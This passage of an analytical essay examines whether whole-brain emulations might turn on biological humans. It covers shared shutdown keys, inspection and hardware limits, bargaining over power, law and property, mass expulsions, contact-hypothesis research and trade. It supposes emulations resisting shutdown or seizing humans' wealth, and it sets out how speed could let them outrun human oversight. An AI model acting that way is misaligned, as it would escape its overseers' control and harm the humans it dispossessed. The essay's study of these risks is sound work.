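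Biological humans and emulations could share control of the switch. For example, a shutdown might require three of five keys, with two held by biological humans, two by emulations and one by somebody both sides trusted, so that neither side could act alone. The two sides would probably argue bitterly over who held the fifth key. The arrangement would also be slow. If the keyholders took an hour to meet and agree, fast emulations would have six weeks of subjective time to finish whatever the shutdown was supposed to stop. At least some keyholders would therefore have to be fast themselves, either emulations or other AI.

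Making a shutdown less terrible for emulations would help. Jervis describes a proposal to guarantee white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they left the country. He thought the guarantee would make them more likely to stay, because nobody would need to rush to get out first. Similarly, a data centre could save the state of every emulation before it stopped, and a foreign trustee could hold the copies and restart them by a fixed date. Emulations that trusted this guarantee would have less reason to attack at the first sign of danger. They would still lose a lot, since a one-month pause would put them 82 subjective years behind colleagues elsewhere.

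### Inspection and dispersal

Inspectors could estimate roughly how much computing went on inside a building without reading any emulation's mind, because computers use electricity and give off heat that can be metered from outside. These measurements would reveal a large secret increase in the number of emulations, but not whether the new ones were nurses or hackers. Human inspectors who visited once a month would miss decades of the emulations' subjective time between visits, but Shulman's mixed teams of emulated inspectors could keep up.

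Dispersal would make a single devastating strike harder, but how threatening it was would depend heavily on what each side dispersed. Jervis thinks the best kind of safety is passive. It protects a country that others betray, but gives it no means to threaten them and leaves it with a lot to lose if cooperation breaks down. Saved states of emulations in a foreign vault come close to this. They can't attack anyone while in storage, and emulations would still lose their jobs, homes and recent memories in a war. A superorganism that didn't mind those losses would be an exception. Running emulations in many places, with their own power stations and robots, would be much more threatening. Emulations that spread out also couldn't talk comfortably over long distances, and more of them could end up on small islands that were hard to defend.

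The two sides could also make captured hardware less useful. Russia built its railways to a wider gauge than its neighbours', which made it harder for an invader to bring in supplies by train and equally hard for Russia to invade. Processors that ran only software approved by their owners might work in a similar way. An army that seized a data centre couldn't use the machines unless it could bypass this restriction, so it would have less reason to attack.

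### Handing over control slowly

Small steps help most when the two sides are bargaining over a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more, and the Soviet Union invaded. Fearon adds that war over a source of power is possible only if even the smallest transfer sharply changes the odds of victory. Humans who controlled a hundred data centres could hand them over one at a time and stop once emulations would rather keep what they had than fight for the rest, but they could not hand over a single master switch in stages.

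It is harder to manage a shift in power that comes from growth. In Fearon's full model, the bargaining goes on forever and people value future gains somewhat less than present ones. Let *d* be the value that biological humans put on next year's gains compared with this year's, and let *b* be what a war would cost them, measured in years' worth of the whole stake. They do better to attack if

*d* × (emulations' chance of winning next year) − (their chance now) > *b* × (1 − *d*)²

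If *d* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.1, the right-hand side is almost zero, and the emulations' chance of winning can safely grow by only about 5 per cent a year, from 0.3 to a little under 0.32 in the first year. At that pace it would take about 21 years to reach 0.9, whereas Hanson expects the era of emulations to last perhaps a year or two. A more destructive war would allow only slightly faster growth. If it cost humans ten years' worth of the stake, the chance could rise from 0.3 to about 0.34 in the first year.

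Emulations might therefore have good reason to limit their future strength while they were still weak. They might do this by leaving some of their power stations under human control or by accepting a cap on new hardware. In the two-period example, if they could hold their later chance of winning at 0.6 instead of 0.9, biological humans would get at least 1.3 by waiting and emulations would get at least 0.5. Each side would then do at least as well as it could expect to do in a war, so neither would have to fight.

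Such a limit would be hard to keep in force. The United States and Japan tried something similar in 1922. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, so neither could easily attack the other near home. Jervis considers the naval treaties perhaps the most ambitious attempt to help both sides' defences, and they worked for a time. But Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, the limits expired at the end of 1936, and five years later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. A treaty with emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would have to survive about 14,000 years of their experience to last the same 14 calendar years.

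## Law, property and the difficulty of uniting against a minority

Fearon's bargaining examples treat emulations as a single side that chooses whether to fight. In practice, a few emulations would have to persuade a great many others to turn on biological humans, and Hanson thinks this would usually be difficult enough to prevent an attack.

### Why short people don't kill tall people

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asks what would happen if short people revolted tonight and killed all the tall people. Most societies contain many groups that could take over by force if their members acted together, yet such revolts are rare. Short people know that blond people might be next, and that nobody could say where the killing would stop. They also have tall friends. Hanson thinks violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or between masters and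 slaves.

He describes the drawbacks more fully in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, a 2009 blog post. Almost everyone could in principle agree to rob some small group, such as retirees or the idle rich. Organizing the robbery would take considerable resources, so the victims would have to own enough to make it worthwhile. One success would make the next robbery easier to organize, so each robber would have more to fear. The robbers would have especially much to lose by attacking victims with many connections. Those victims would hear of the plan early, retaliate against whoever proposed it and suggest robbing somebody else instead, and their ruin would hurt their friends and business partners.

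How afraid would the attackers have to be? Suppose biological humans own 5 per cent of all wealth, and emulations seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each emulation becomes 5/95, or about 5.3 per cent, richer. But suppose the seizure also creates a chance *q* that the emulation will later lose everything in the same way. On average, it ends up poorer if

1.053 × (1 − *q*) < 1

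which is true whenever *q* is above 5 per cent. The threshold always equals the victims' share of wealth, so this fear protects a poor minority better than a rich one. (The cost of the attack itself would lower the threshold further.)

By this reasoning, biological humans would be most tempting to rob at the start, when they owned nearly everything. Emulations would then be few, and most would still have close friends and relatives who were biological humans. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson expects the fraction of income that humans control to fall slowly, which would leave less to take. Caplan expects humans to keep all the wealth. If he is right, emulations would have no property of their own to worry about, so this part of Hanson's argument would give them no reason for restraint.

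### The retirees of the new world

Hanson applies the same reasoning when he compares biological humans to retirees. In a passage of *The Age of Em* quoted in Caplan's 2016 Econlib review, he calls it a "reasonable hope" that humans become the retirees of the emulations' world. People today don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because that would threaten the legal and financial system everyone relies on, and partly because they have direct social ties to them. Hanson says emulations may hold back for the same reasons if they use the same institutions as humans, or closely connected ones, and keep many ties to ordinary humans.

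The second condition looks hard to meet. Almost every family today includes someone old, but if employers copied only a few hundred people, hardly any biological humans would have a friend or relative among the emulations. Workers also expect to grow old themselves, but no emulation expects to become biological. Hanson acknowledges this difference and replies that emulations will also retire and be vulnerable in similar ways once they do.

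That reply is only as strong as the legal connection between the two kinds of retiree. Retired emulations would fight a law that confiscated the savings of everyone who thought at human speed, because it would ruin them, but a law that confiscated the savings of everyone with a biological body would not apply to them. Biological humans would be safer if they and the emulations held shares in the same funds, because it would then be hard to seize one group's savings without disturbing the other's. Hanson's 1994 essay recommends mutual funds to ordinary people, though as insurance against falling wages.

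This reasoning leads him, in the same essay, to advise against segregating uploads. He wants them to live and work with ordinary people, and to lend and sell through the same institutions. He thinks it would be especially unwise to tax them very heavily or treat them as property. Elsewhere he compares the problem to choosing a foreign country to retire in. A sensible retiree would care much more about whether the locals respected property than about how they answered a survey of values.

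### What the law depends on

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, at first doubted that law could protect people from machines much more powerful than they are. She came to partly agree with Hanson, but her explanation of why law might work also shows how it could fail.

Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants. Grace describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack, so that even strong attackers face someone stronger. To escape punishment, the attackers have to get a majority (measured by power) to change sides at the same time. Anyone they approach might expose them, and could be punished just for keeping quiet.

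The number of independent parties therefore matters a lot. Suppose there are 1,000 equally powerful clans, each with a 1 per cent chance of exposing any plot it hears about. A plotting clan needs 500 others for a majority, and the chance that all of them keep the secret is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. With only five clans, the plotter needs two others, and the chance rises to 98 per cent. Biological humans could therefore be fairly safe among a thousand rival clans even if they were quite helpless. Grace similarly argues that three AI agents with as much power as everyone else combined would find a takeover easier than millions would, but that the weakness of humans need not matter if enough powerful agents uphold the law.

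Grace also noticed a flaw in Hanson's examples. Most people wouldn't want to rob the elderly or left-handed people even if it were easy, so their safety might be due to compassion rather than law. She thought a better test was how societies treat people whom many would happily rob, such as criminals and hated minorities. She guessed that law usually protects even them to some extent, though she had not looked into it closely. She worried that AI might lack compassion, but a faithful emulation would start with as much as the person it was copied from.

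Her most important addition is that a clear dividing line can make it easier to unite against a minority. People obey the law partly because they expect most others to side with it. If society divides cleanly in two, someone who proposes robbing the smaller part can expect support from the larger part, and everyone who hears the proposal can expect the same. Nobody needs to plot in secret, because the boundary is a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for people to converge on it without discussion.

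A clear boundary between attackers and victims also makes the attack look safer to the attackers. If short people killed tall people, blond people would have reason to fear being next. But if emulations robbed biological humans and saw no equally obvious division among themselves, each could believe that there would be no further robberies. In the calculation above, *q* would be close to zero, and even a minority with 1 per cent of the wealth would be worth robbing if the attack itself cost little.

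So Grace would prefer a wide variety of machines and human-machine mixtures, because they would blur the boundary between the two groups. Friendships and trade between the groups would also help, by making it less obvious who would side with whom. She thinks it would be terrible to build a division into the system from the start, for example by giving the groups different laws. This is a stronger reason for Hanson's advice than the one about tall friends, since it applies even to emulations who have never met a biological human.

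Some boundaries also make people easier to organize. The political scientist Robert Bates argued that politicians can build ethnic coalitions more easily than other kinds because their members often share a language and culture. Fearon finds this fairly convincing in *Why Ethnic Politics and “Pork” Tend to Go Together*, since building a coalition requires a lot of communication. The speed at which emulations run would have much the same effect as language, because a fast emulation could canvass thousands of others in the time it took a biological human to answer one question.

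### How often neighbours fight

Some good evidence supports Hanson's claim that such attacks are rare. Fearon and Laitin (1996), in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, complain that journalists and scholars give the impression that ethnic groups usually fight, when peace between them is far more common. They compared recorded violence with the number of opportunities for it among neighbouring ethnic groups in sub-Saharan Africa between 1960 and 1979, and found about five outbreaks of ethnic violence for every 10,000 that could have happened in a given year. The count covers only recorded incidents and ends before the Rwandan genocide of 1994.

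Fearon and Laitin explain peace between groups by what each group knows about its own members. If a stranger from another group cheats you, you may be unable to tell that person from the rest of the group, but the stranger's neighbours can. Groups can keep order through what Fearon and Laitin call in-group policing, in which each group punishes its own members for wronging outsiders and the outsiders leave the matter to that group. Fear can also keep order. If everyone expects a single crime to set off revenge against the criminal's whole group, people take care not to commit one. Fear can keep the peace for a long time, but one drunken murder may end it, whereas in-group policing contains the damage.

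Clans would be well suited to policing themselves. A biological human robbed by one of a million identical emulations could hardly identify the culprit, but the clan could check its own records, and would have a reason to if outsiders held it responsible. In a 1994 essay, Hanson suggests lending to a whole family of copies at once, or refusing loans to any upload whose copy has deliberately defaulted. He also mentions holding all copies liable for one copy's crimes, with insurance to spread the cost of fines.

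Biological humans would have more trouble keeping their side of the arrangement. If a human sabotaged a data centre and the police took a week to make an arrest, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that week as 19 years. Long before the arrest, they might conclude that humans were protecting their own criminals. Humans would probably need faster police, either emulated or artificial, to punish offences against emulations in time.

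A group that can discipline its members can also force them to take part in an attack. Bhavnani and Backer extended Fearon and Laitin's model to explain why some ethnic conflicts are much bloodier than others, and they connect sanctions within a group to extreme violence. In Rwanda, Hutu militias killed Hutus who opposed the genocide or sheltered Tutsis. A clan that could reliably stop its members from stealing from humans would be equally able to punish members who refused to steal.

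### When the government is the robber

Hanson's short people have to plot in secret because the authorities would stop them. Idi Amin, as president of Uganda, could act openly, and in August 1972 he announced that the country's Asians had 90 days to leave. They or their ancestors had come from the Indian subcontinent under British rule, and they dominated trade and the skilled professions. According to Good Authority (2022), Amin expelled more than 50,000 people, nearly 20,000 of them Ugandan citizens, and let each take $120 and about 220 kilograms of belongings. His military allies took over the property and income left behind. The poorest Ugandans gained nothing, and a prosperous economy collapsed.

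Few minorities have been more closely tied to the rest of an economy than Uganda's Asians, but Idi Amin still expelled them. Those ties may have made things worse, because people resented the Asian shopkeepers they dealt with every day. The expulsion was very popular. Hanson's slippery slope was real, since Amin's regime also killed a great many Black Ugandans, but fear of it did not protect the Asians. Biological humans in Hanson's scenario would be a similarly conspicuous group of owners, and they would be easier to do without because they would have no jobs.

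In an older case, Greece and Turkey signed a treaty at Lausanne in 1923 to exchange their minorities. The exchange uprooted well over a million people, although many had already fled. The negotiators sorted people by religion, so Turkish-speaking Christians had to go to Greece and Greek-speaking Muslims to Turkey, even though they shared a language with their neighbours. The two governments took over most of the abandoned property, and the promised compensation largely fell short. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, counts the agreement as one of 19 such "transfers" or "exchanges" in Europe in the early twentieth century.

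Meghan Garrity, the political scientist who wrote the Good Authority article, counted 139 cases between 1900 and 2020 in which a government removed an ethnic, racial, religious or national group en masse (*Introducing the Government-Sponsored Mass Expulsion Dataset*, 2022). These expulsions affected more than 30 million people, and democracies carried out 17 per cent of the expulsions. In the most recent 50 years, governments began an average of 1.56 expulsions a year, which is a yearly risk of about 0.9 per cent for each of roughly 170 countries. If every country faced that average risk, each would have an even chance of expelling some group within 75 years. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 75 years in 27 days.

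Garrity also notes that governments often expel the same group more than once. The Dominican Republic expelled Haitians four times between 1991 and 2015, and Angola expelled Congolese four times between 2003 and 2018. This fits Grace's point about dividing lines, because the majority could apparently watch several expulsions without concluding that it would be expelled next.

Mass killing is rarer, and it usually follows some larger breakdown. In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, Harff (2003) examined 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, of which 35 led to genocide or political mass murder. The risk was higher after severe political upheaval or an earlier genocide, in countries that traded little, and under rulers who were autocrats, held an ideology that excluded some group, or came from an ethnic minority. Her model classified 74 per cent of the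 past cases correctly.

Explaining past cases is easier than predicting new ones. *New Lessons Learned?* (Hazlett, 2011) found that Harff's model gave no usable forecast without adjustments, and questioned the importance of earlier genocide and the rulers' ethnicity. Forecasters now use many more variables. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* (2025) includes recent coup attempts, discrimination and unequal civil liberties between social groups. The estimated risk is modest even near the top of its list. India ranked fourth of 168 countries, with an estimated 7.5 per cent chance of a new mass killing by the end of 2026, according to The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities*.

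The arrival of emulations would itself be an enormous upheaval, since every biological worker might lose their job within a few years. If the law also gave the two groups different civil liberties, that would add another of the forecasters' warning signs. Either group might be the victim. A small biological population governing a trillion emulations would fit Harff's description of rulers from a minority, although Hazlett's results cast doubt on that factor.

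A government could also dispossess biological humans without expelling or killing anyone. If emulated minds ran at 1,000 times human speed, a special tax of 1 per cent per subjective year would leave biological humans with 0.004 per cent of their original share of wealth after one calendar year. Grace mentions this weakness too, noting that it isn't hard to steal from minorities under the guise of justice.

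### Half a per cent per generation

Caplan offers his estimate of a 40 per cent risk per calendar year as an objection to Hanson's hope. If each generation seizes biological humans' property with probability *h*, the chance that at least one of *n* generations does so is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

Each generation leaves the property alone with probability 1 − *h*, and all *n* of them do so with probability (1 − *h*)^*n*. Caplan sets *h* at 0.5 per cent, so his estimate implies around 100 generations. That is more than most people would fit into the 1,000 subjective years that emulations experience at Hanson's typical speed. With 25 years to a generation, there would be 40. The result depends heavily on both numbers:

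| Chance per generation | 40 generations | 100 generations | 200 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 1% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| 1% | 33% | 63% | 87% |

Caplan doesn't say where the 0.5 per cent comes from, but it isn't outlandish. Fearon and Laitin's rate of five outbreaks per 10,000 opportunities a year, continued for 1,000 years, also gives a 39 per cent chance of at least one. Most of those outbreaks were far smaller than the seizure of a whole group's property, so the comparison may exaggerate the danger. But it does show that the rarity of ethnic violence is less reassuring than it first appears, because the figures that make peace look normal are annual.

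The formula assumes that every generation runs the same risk regardless of what happened before. Suppose instead that nobody knows how stable the legal system is. There is a 95 per cent chance that it is perfectly safe and a 5 per cent chance that it is fragile, in which case the risk of seizure is 10 per cent in each generation. The first generation's risk is still 5% × 10% = 0.5%, as in Caplan's example. But the chance of a seizure within 100 generations is about 5 per cent, because only a fragile system can fail, and it would almost certainly do so in that time. After 50 generations without a seizure, the chance that the system was fragile would be less than 0.03 per cent.

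The risk per generation could also grow. If it rose steadily from 0.5 per cent to 2 per cent over 100 generations, as memories of biological life faded, the cumulative risk would be about 72 per cent. But "generation" may be the wrong unit for beings that don't have to die. The same judges could stay in office for centuries of subjective time, and clans could restart trusted officials from saved states, so each generation would not necessarily decide anew whether to respect human property.

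Hanson makes none of these points in his answer. In *Caplan on Age of Em* he says that Caplan misreads him as offering more reassurance than he can. "A reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry", and even if humans survive the year or two of the emulation era, he can say little about what happens next. Caplan was unsatisfied. In a rejoinder on Econlib, he asked Hanson to forget about guarantees and say whether the calculation was wrong and, if so, why. (Caplan thinks the danger follows from Hanson's picture of emulations, not from his own.)

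Hanson's argument about plotting and slippery slopes gives reasons for *h* to be small but doesn't show how small. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent in a calendar year with 100 generations, *h* would have to be about one in 10,000 per generation. Few legal systems have lasted long enough to test a rate that low. England's has been more or less continuous for about 950 years, which emulations at the typical speed would experience in roughly one calendar year. During those 950 years, Edward I expelled the Jews and took their houses, and Henry VIII seized the property of the monasteries.

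## Contact between emulations and biological humans

Hanson wants emulations and biological humans to live and work together, and Grace thinks friendships between them would blur the boundary that makes a minority easy to rob. These hopes depend on whether contact would improve relations between the two groups. Social psychologists have studied this question among biological humans for more than 70 years, and their findings have become less optimistic as their methods have improved.

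### The contact hypothesis

In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that people become less prejudiced against a group when they get to know its members under the right conditions. Psychologists usually list four conditions: the groups have equal status when they meet, share a goal, cooperate to reach it, and have the support of authorities, law or custom. For example, a white family in the segregated American South might have seen its black maid every day without ever treating her as an equal. Allport didn't expect that kind of contact to help, and he warned that without the right conditions, "the more contact the more trouble".

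The best-known evidence for his hypothesis is Pettigrew and Tropp's *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (2006), which combined 515 studies of about 250,000 people in 38 countries. In 94 per cent of the samples, people who had more contact with a group were less prejudiced against it. The average correlation was about −0.21, so differences in contact account for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in prejudice. The link was also present, though often weaker, where Allport's conditions were missing.

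Even this modest correlation probably overstates the effect of contact. People who dislike immigrants tend to avoid them, so contact and tolerance would be correlated even if contact never changed anyone's mind. Paluck, Green and Green (2019) point out in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* that 95 per cent of the 515 studies did not assign contact at random.

Surveys that follow the same people over time should help show whether contact changes attitudes. *A comparative multi-method re-analysis of the longitudinal evidence for causal intergroup contact* (Friehs, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 31 sets of such surveys, with 33,348 participants. People who generally had more contact than others also had warmer attitudes, with a correlation of about 0.3. But when someone had more contact than was usual for them, their attitudes were hardly any warmer at the next survey.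 Similarly, people who generally had more unpleasant contact had colder attitudes, but when someone had more of it than usual, their attitudes were hardly any colder at the next survey. Most participants were living settled lives among groups they already knew, and only about a quarter of the datasets were large enough to detect small effects reliably. We may therefore learn little from these results about a biological human's first conversation with an emulation.

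### What randomised trials have found

Paluck, Green and Green found only 27 experiments that assigned contact at random and measured the results at least a day later. On average, contact reduced prejudice by 0.39 standard deviations, but larger experiments found smaller effects, and the three with analysis plans published in advance averaged 0.016. None of the 27 tested contact between ethnic or racial groups among people over 25.

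Many more trials have appeared since. Lowe's *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (2025) reviewed 41 experiments registered in advance and counted only the outcomes researchers had named as most important. Where he could separate contact from the rest of the programme, its average effect was 0.08 standard deviations, about enough to raise the share of people giving a friendly answer from 50 to 54 per cent. Clochard's *Reducing Prejudice* (2026) also included unregistered experiments and a wider range of outcomes. He found an average effect of 0.29 across 61 papers but 0.15 among the registered ones, and signs that researchers had left weak results unpublished.

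The registered trials are the better guide, and they suggest that contact usually helps a little. In the experiments that Balliet and colleagues combined, people favoured their own group by 0.32 standard deviations. If that figure is comparable with the effect of contact in the trials, which is far from certain, a typical contact programme would remove between a quarter and a half of that favouritism.

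### Teammates, opponents and strangers

*Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa, 2020) describes football leagues that Mousa organized in northern Iraq for Christians whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes. Many of them suspected their Muslim neighbours of helping the attackers. Mousa recruited 42 amateur Christian teams and, in the main experiment, gave each team three extra players, choosing at random whether a team got Muslims or more Christians. The season lasted two months.

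Christians from the mixed teams were 13 percentage points more willing to join a mixed team the next season. They were 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship prize, and 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims six months later. But Mousa found no detectable change in how they treated Muslims outside football. They were not clearly more likely to attend a mixed dinner or to use an $8 voucher at a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul, and they felt no more comfortable with Muslim neighbours.

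Lowe's earlier study, *Types of Contact* (2021), compared playing with people and playing against them. He randomly assigned Indian men from different castes to cricket teams and randomly chose their opponents. Men whose teammates all came from other castes picked about 50 per cent more players from other castes for a future match. Playing against other castes tended to reduce friendly contact with them, though that estimate was imprecise.

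Merely seeing strangers can worsen people's attitudes toward their group. Ryan Enos paid pairs of Spanish speakers to wait on railway platforms in mostly white suburbs of Boston every working day for two weeks. Green describes in *Attitudes Towards Immigrants Among Boston-area Commuters* how Enos surveyed passengers at nine stations before and after. After three days, those who had shared a platform with the Spanish speakers were more likely than other passengers to want less immigration. The difference was smaller after ten days, perhaps because passengers were getting used to the newcomers. Biological humans might react similarly if they suddenly began to hear emulated voices in every shop and office.

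Lowe compared different results from the same experiments and found that contact had a larger effect on how people treated those they had met than on how they treated the rest of the group, by 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations. This is a serious limitation for biological humans, because an emulation who had played in a mixed team might fight hard for a former teammate's pension and still vote to tax biological humans as a class.

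### Groups that have fought

Mousa notes that only a handful of contact studies involve groups in conflict, where contact is more likely to be unpleasant. Two of the largest efforts had disappointing results. In Nigeria, Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren gave Christian and Muslim men 16 weeks of computer classes. Prejudice did not fall in the mixed classes. Men in these classes discriminated less than men in single-religion classes, but only because the single-religion classes increased discrimination. In Afghanistan, a job-training programme gave local people more than 300 hours with migrants, and Lowe reports that it changed neither their attitudes nor their behaviour.

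A third project, also in Nigeria, was more successful. Farmers and herders in ten communities formed joint committees, spent $27,000 on things both groups needed, such as boreholes, and discussed the causes of their conflict, while mediators worked with their leaders. After 18 months, people in these communities felt safer and thought better of the other group than people in five comparison communities did. The trial was small, and nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from contact rather than the money or the mediation. Contact might do even less for emulations and biological humans who already feared each other's weapons and off switches.

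### The four conditions in a world of emulations

Equal status would be the hardest condition to meet. In Hanson's scenario biological humans no longer work, so they would meet emulations mostly as landlords or clients. Allport's condition requires equality only in the situation where people meet, so two members of a choir can satisfy it even if one employs the other. But emulations and biological humans might be unequal even in a shared hobby, since an emulation that slowed down to play chess with a biological human might have centuries of practice. Equal status does seem to matter. In a Mexican experiment that Lowe describes, people worked for ten minutes with a supporter of a rival party. Some knew that both partners' answers would count equally towards their reward, and others knew that only one partner's would. Both groups became more tolerant at first, but the change lasted only among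 those whose answers counted equally. The best time for equal contact would be the first few years, when emulations and biological humans might still be doing the same jobs.

The two groups would have some common goals, such as preventing a war or a blackout. Shared problems helped at Robbers Cave, but those took hours or days to solve. A dam that takes five years to build would take 5,000 subjective years for an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, and few emulations would think of it as a project they were working on. Clochard found, surprisingly, that experiments with more clearly shared goals had smaller effects. But he was comparing very different experiments, and nearly all had fairly strong common goals. Lowe's cricket leagues, which varied the goal at random, are better evidence that being on the same side helps.

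Cooperation between groups can improve attitudes but reduce output, which employers would notice. Arkadev Ghosh mixed Hindu and Muslim workers in an Indian factory. On assembly lines, where each worker depended on the others, mixed teams produced less, but the Hindus' attitudes to Muslims improved. In jobs that needed little coordination, mixing did not reduce output, but attitudes improved little. A team of emulations that had to wait for a biological colleague at every step would lose far more output than Ghosh's workers did, and a firm that paid wages close to upkeep could not afford the loss.

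Governments could supply institutional support by paying for mixed teams, schools or clubs. Whether this worked would depend on whose approval people cared about. *Inclusive social norms and nationals' positive intergroup orientations toward refugees* describes an experiment in which prejudiced participants imagined either a pleasant or an unpleasant meeting with a refugee. Those who imagined a pleasant meeting felt more positive about refugees, but only if they had learned that their society favoured inclusion. An emulation might care more about its clan's approval than about a human government's.

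Meeting all four conditions would still not guarantee much. Norwegian army recruits who shared rooms during eight weeks of training had the same rank, goals and commanders. Those who lived with ethnic minorities came to rate immigrants' work ethic more highly, but were no more likely to think that immigrants made Norway a better place to live. Lowe found that face-to-face trials meeting all four conditions had, if anything, slightly smaller effects than the others.

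### Too few biological humans to go round

Suppose again that there are eight billion biological humans and a trillion emulations, or 125 emulations for each human. If every biological human had ten emulated friends, at most 8 per cent of emulations would have a biological friend. A human who spent all 16 waking hours talking to emulations could give each of the 125 less than eight minutes a day. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would then get less than three minutes of a human's time per subjective year.

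Only emulations would be short of contact with the other group, since every biological human could easily know several emulations. Contact might therefore make biological humans much friendlier to emulations but hardly change the attitudes of emulations, who would probably have more power.

*Intergroup attitudes and contact between Spanish and immigrant-background adolescents using network analysis* cites research by Laurence and colleagues, which found that the growing size of an out-group was related to people's attitudes towards it only in segregated communities, where people felt more threatened and had worse contact. In Indonesia, a resettlement programme produced more integration in villages with many small ethnic groups than in those with a few large ones. Emulations and biological humans might therefore mix more easily if the emulations came from many clans and nations than if each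 side formed a single bloc.

Copying offers a way around the shortage. Suppose an employer is about to make a million copies of an emulated accountant. If she first spends a month working with biological humans at human speed, every copy will remember it, and the extra computing, divided among the copies, comes to less than three seconds each. The delay would be a much bigger drawback, because her faster competitors would gain decades of experience in that month. It would matter much less at the beginning, before emulations ran fast.

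Whether she met one biological human or several would also matter. In an Indian experiment that Lowe helped to run, some Hindus worked with the same Muslim for six days and others with a different Muslim each day. Working with one person created stronger personal ties, but only working with several changed beliefs about Muslims in general. Neither arrangement changed how the Hindus behaved towards Muslims they had not met. A million accountants who all remembered the same likeable biological colleague might think of him as an exception among biological humans.

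### Substitutes for meeting in person

Mixed workplaces and schools are the most obvious substitute for friendship, but the evidence for them is weak. Besides the studies in the Norwegian army and the Indian factory, researchers have randomised seating plans in Hungarian schools, so children spent several hundred hours beside a classmate from another ethnic group. The researchers detected no effect on discrimination or friendship among more than 2,000 pupils.

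The evidence for contact in shared virtual places is somewhat better. Lowe unexpectedly found that online contact had effects about 0.25 standard deviations larger than contact in person. In one trial, Americans who chatted online about the 2020 election with a supporter of the other party felt less hostile to that party three days later. But Lowe had only seven online experiments, six of them about party politics and six using only text. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear. None of the experiments involved groups that thought at different speeds. A faster emulation would have to slow down to chat with a biological human, or exchange letters instead.

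Stories can reach emulations who will never meet a biological human. After the Egyptian footballer Mohamed Salah joined Liverpool in 2017, hate crimes in the area were 16 per cent lower than researchers would have expected, and Liverpool fans posted about half as many anti-Muslim tweets as fans of similar clubs. Fiction has worked in a harder case, among Rwandans who included genocide survivors and prisoners. Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2009) had groups of them listen for a year to a radio soap opera about two feuding communities, while other groups listened to one about health. The drama about the feud changed what listeners thought was normal and some of their behaviour, but did little to change their personal beliefs. Emulations could cheaply make both dramas like this and hostile ones.

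The most promising substitute for direct contact may be emulations who speak up for biological humans to other emulations. In Florida, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla sent canvassers door to door for short conversations that encouraged people to take a transgender person's perspective. Tolerance rose by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, and by about half as much in later experiments. Transgender and non-transgender canvassers had similar effects, so an emulation might be able to advocate for biological humans about as well as a biological human could. It could also talk to other emulations at their own speed, and a clan could copy it as often as needed.

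Conversations within a group can strongly influence its members even without a trained advocate. In an experiment in Chennai, Webb (2024) found that people choosing someone to deliver groceries were 32 per cent less likely to pick a transgender worker, but that this bias disappeared among those who first discussed the choice with two neighbours. Webb argues that most of what the neighbours said favoured the transgender workers and was persuasive. Emulations who mostly heard complaints about their landlords might instead persuade one another to think worse of them.

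## Trade and economic dependence

Emulations who disliked biological humans might still trade with them, and people have long hoped that trade discourages violence. Montesquieu argued in 1748 that two nations that trade come to depend on each other and so tend towards peace. But biological humans would need something to sell, and emulations would have to value it more than what they could gain by taking biological humans' property.

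### Trading with someone who is better at everything

Two people can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything, as long as their relative costs differ. Economists call this comparative advantage. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example that works equally well for emulations. A biological human needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An emulation needs only 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. They agree to swap one video made by the human for two hamburgers made by the emulation:

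| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Human's cost of two hamburgers | 20,000 joules | 10,000 joules |
| Emulation's cost of one video | 20 joules | 10 joules |

The swap halves what each side has to use. But if the emulation also needed 5 joules to make a video, each side would give up exactly one hamburger per video, and no swap could help both. This second case may be closer to what would happen. Hanson told MIT IDE that ordinary machines are so unlike people that each can be better at many jobs, whereas emulations would be very close substitutes for biological humans. Emulations and humans would probably also give up similar amounts of one good to make another.

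Dealing with slow partners also uses energy. The emulation saves only 10 joules on each swap, so it would stop trading if finding a human, waiting for the video and checking it used more than that. A reader commenting on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* compares the problem to letting a toddler cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients.

Even if trade continued, biological humans might not earn enough from it to live on. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but not how the two sides divide the gains. If an emulation could do a day's accounts for a cent's worth of computing, nobody would pay a biological accountant more than a cent a day. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes a similar point about horses, whose numbers have fallen. According to another comment under the essay on horses, the United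 States had about 20 million in 1912 and 4.5 million in 1959.

### Taking instead of trading

In the economist David Ricardo's classic example, England needs 220 hours of work to make one unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needs 170. Both gain by specializing and trading. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that this argument assumes either country can refuse to trade and live by its own work. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still want to use Portuguese workers efficiently, but the theory gives no reason to think they would benefit.

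The same goes for the cat video. Trading for the video saves the emulation 10 joules. Taking the energy the human spends making it would give the emulation 10,000 joules, a thousand times as much and enough to make 500 videos.

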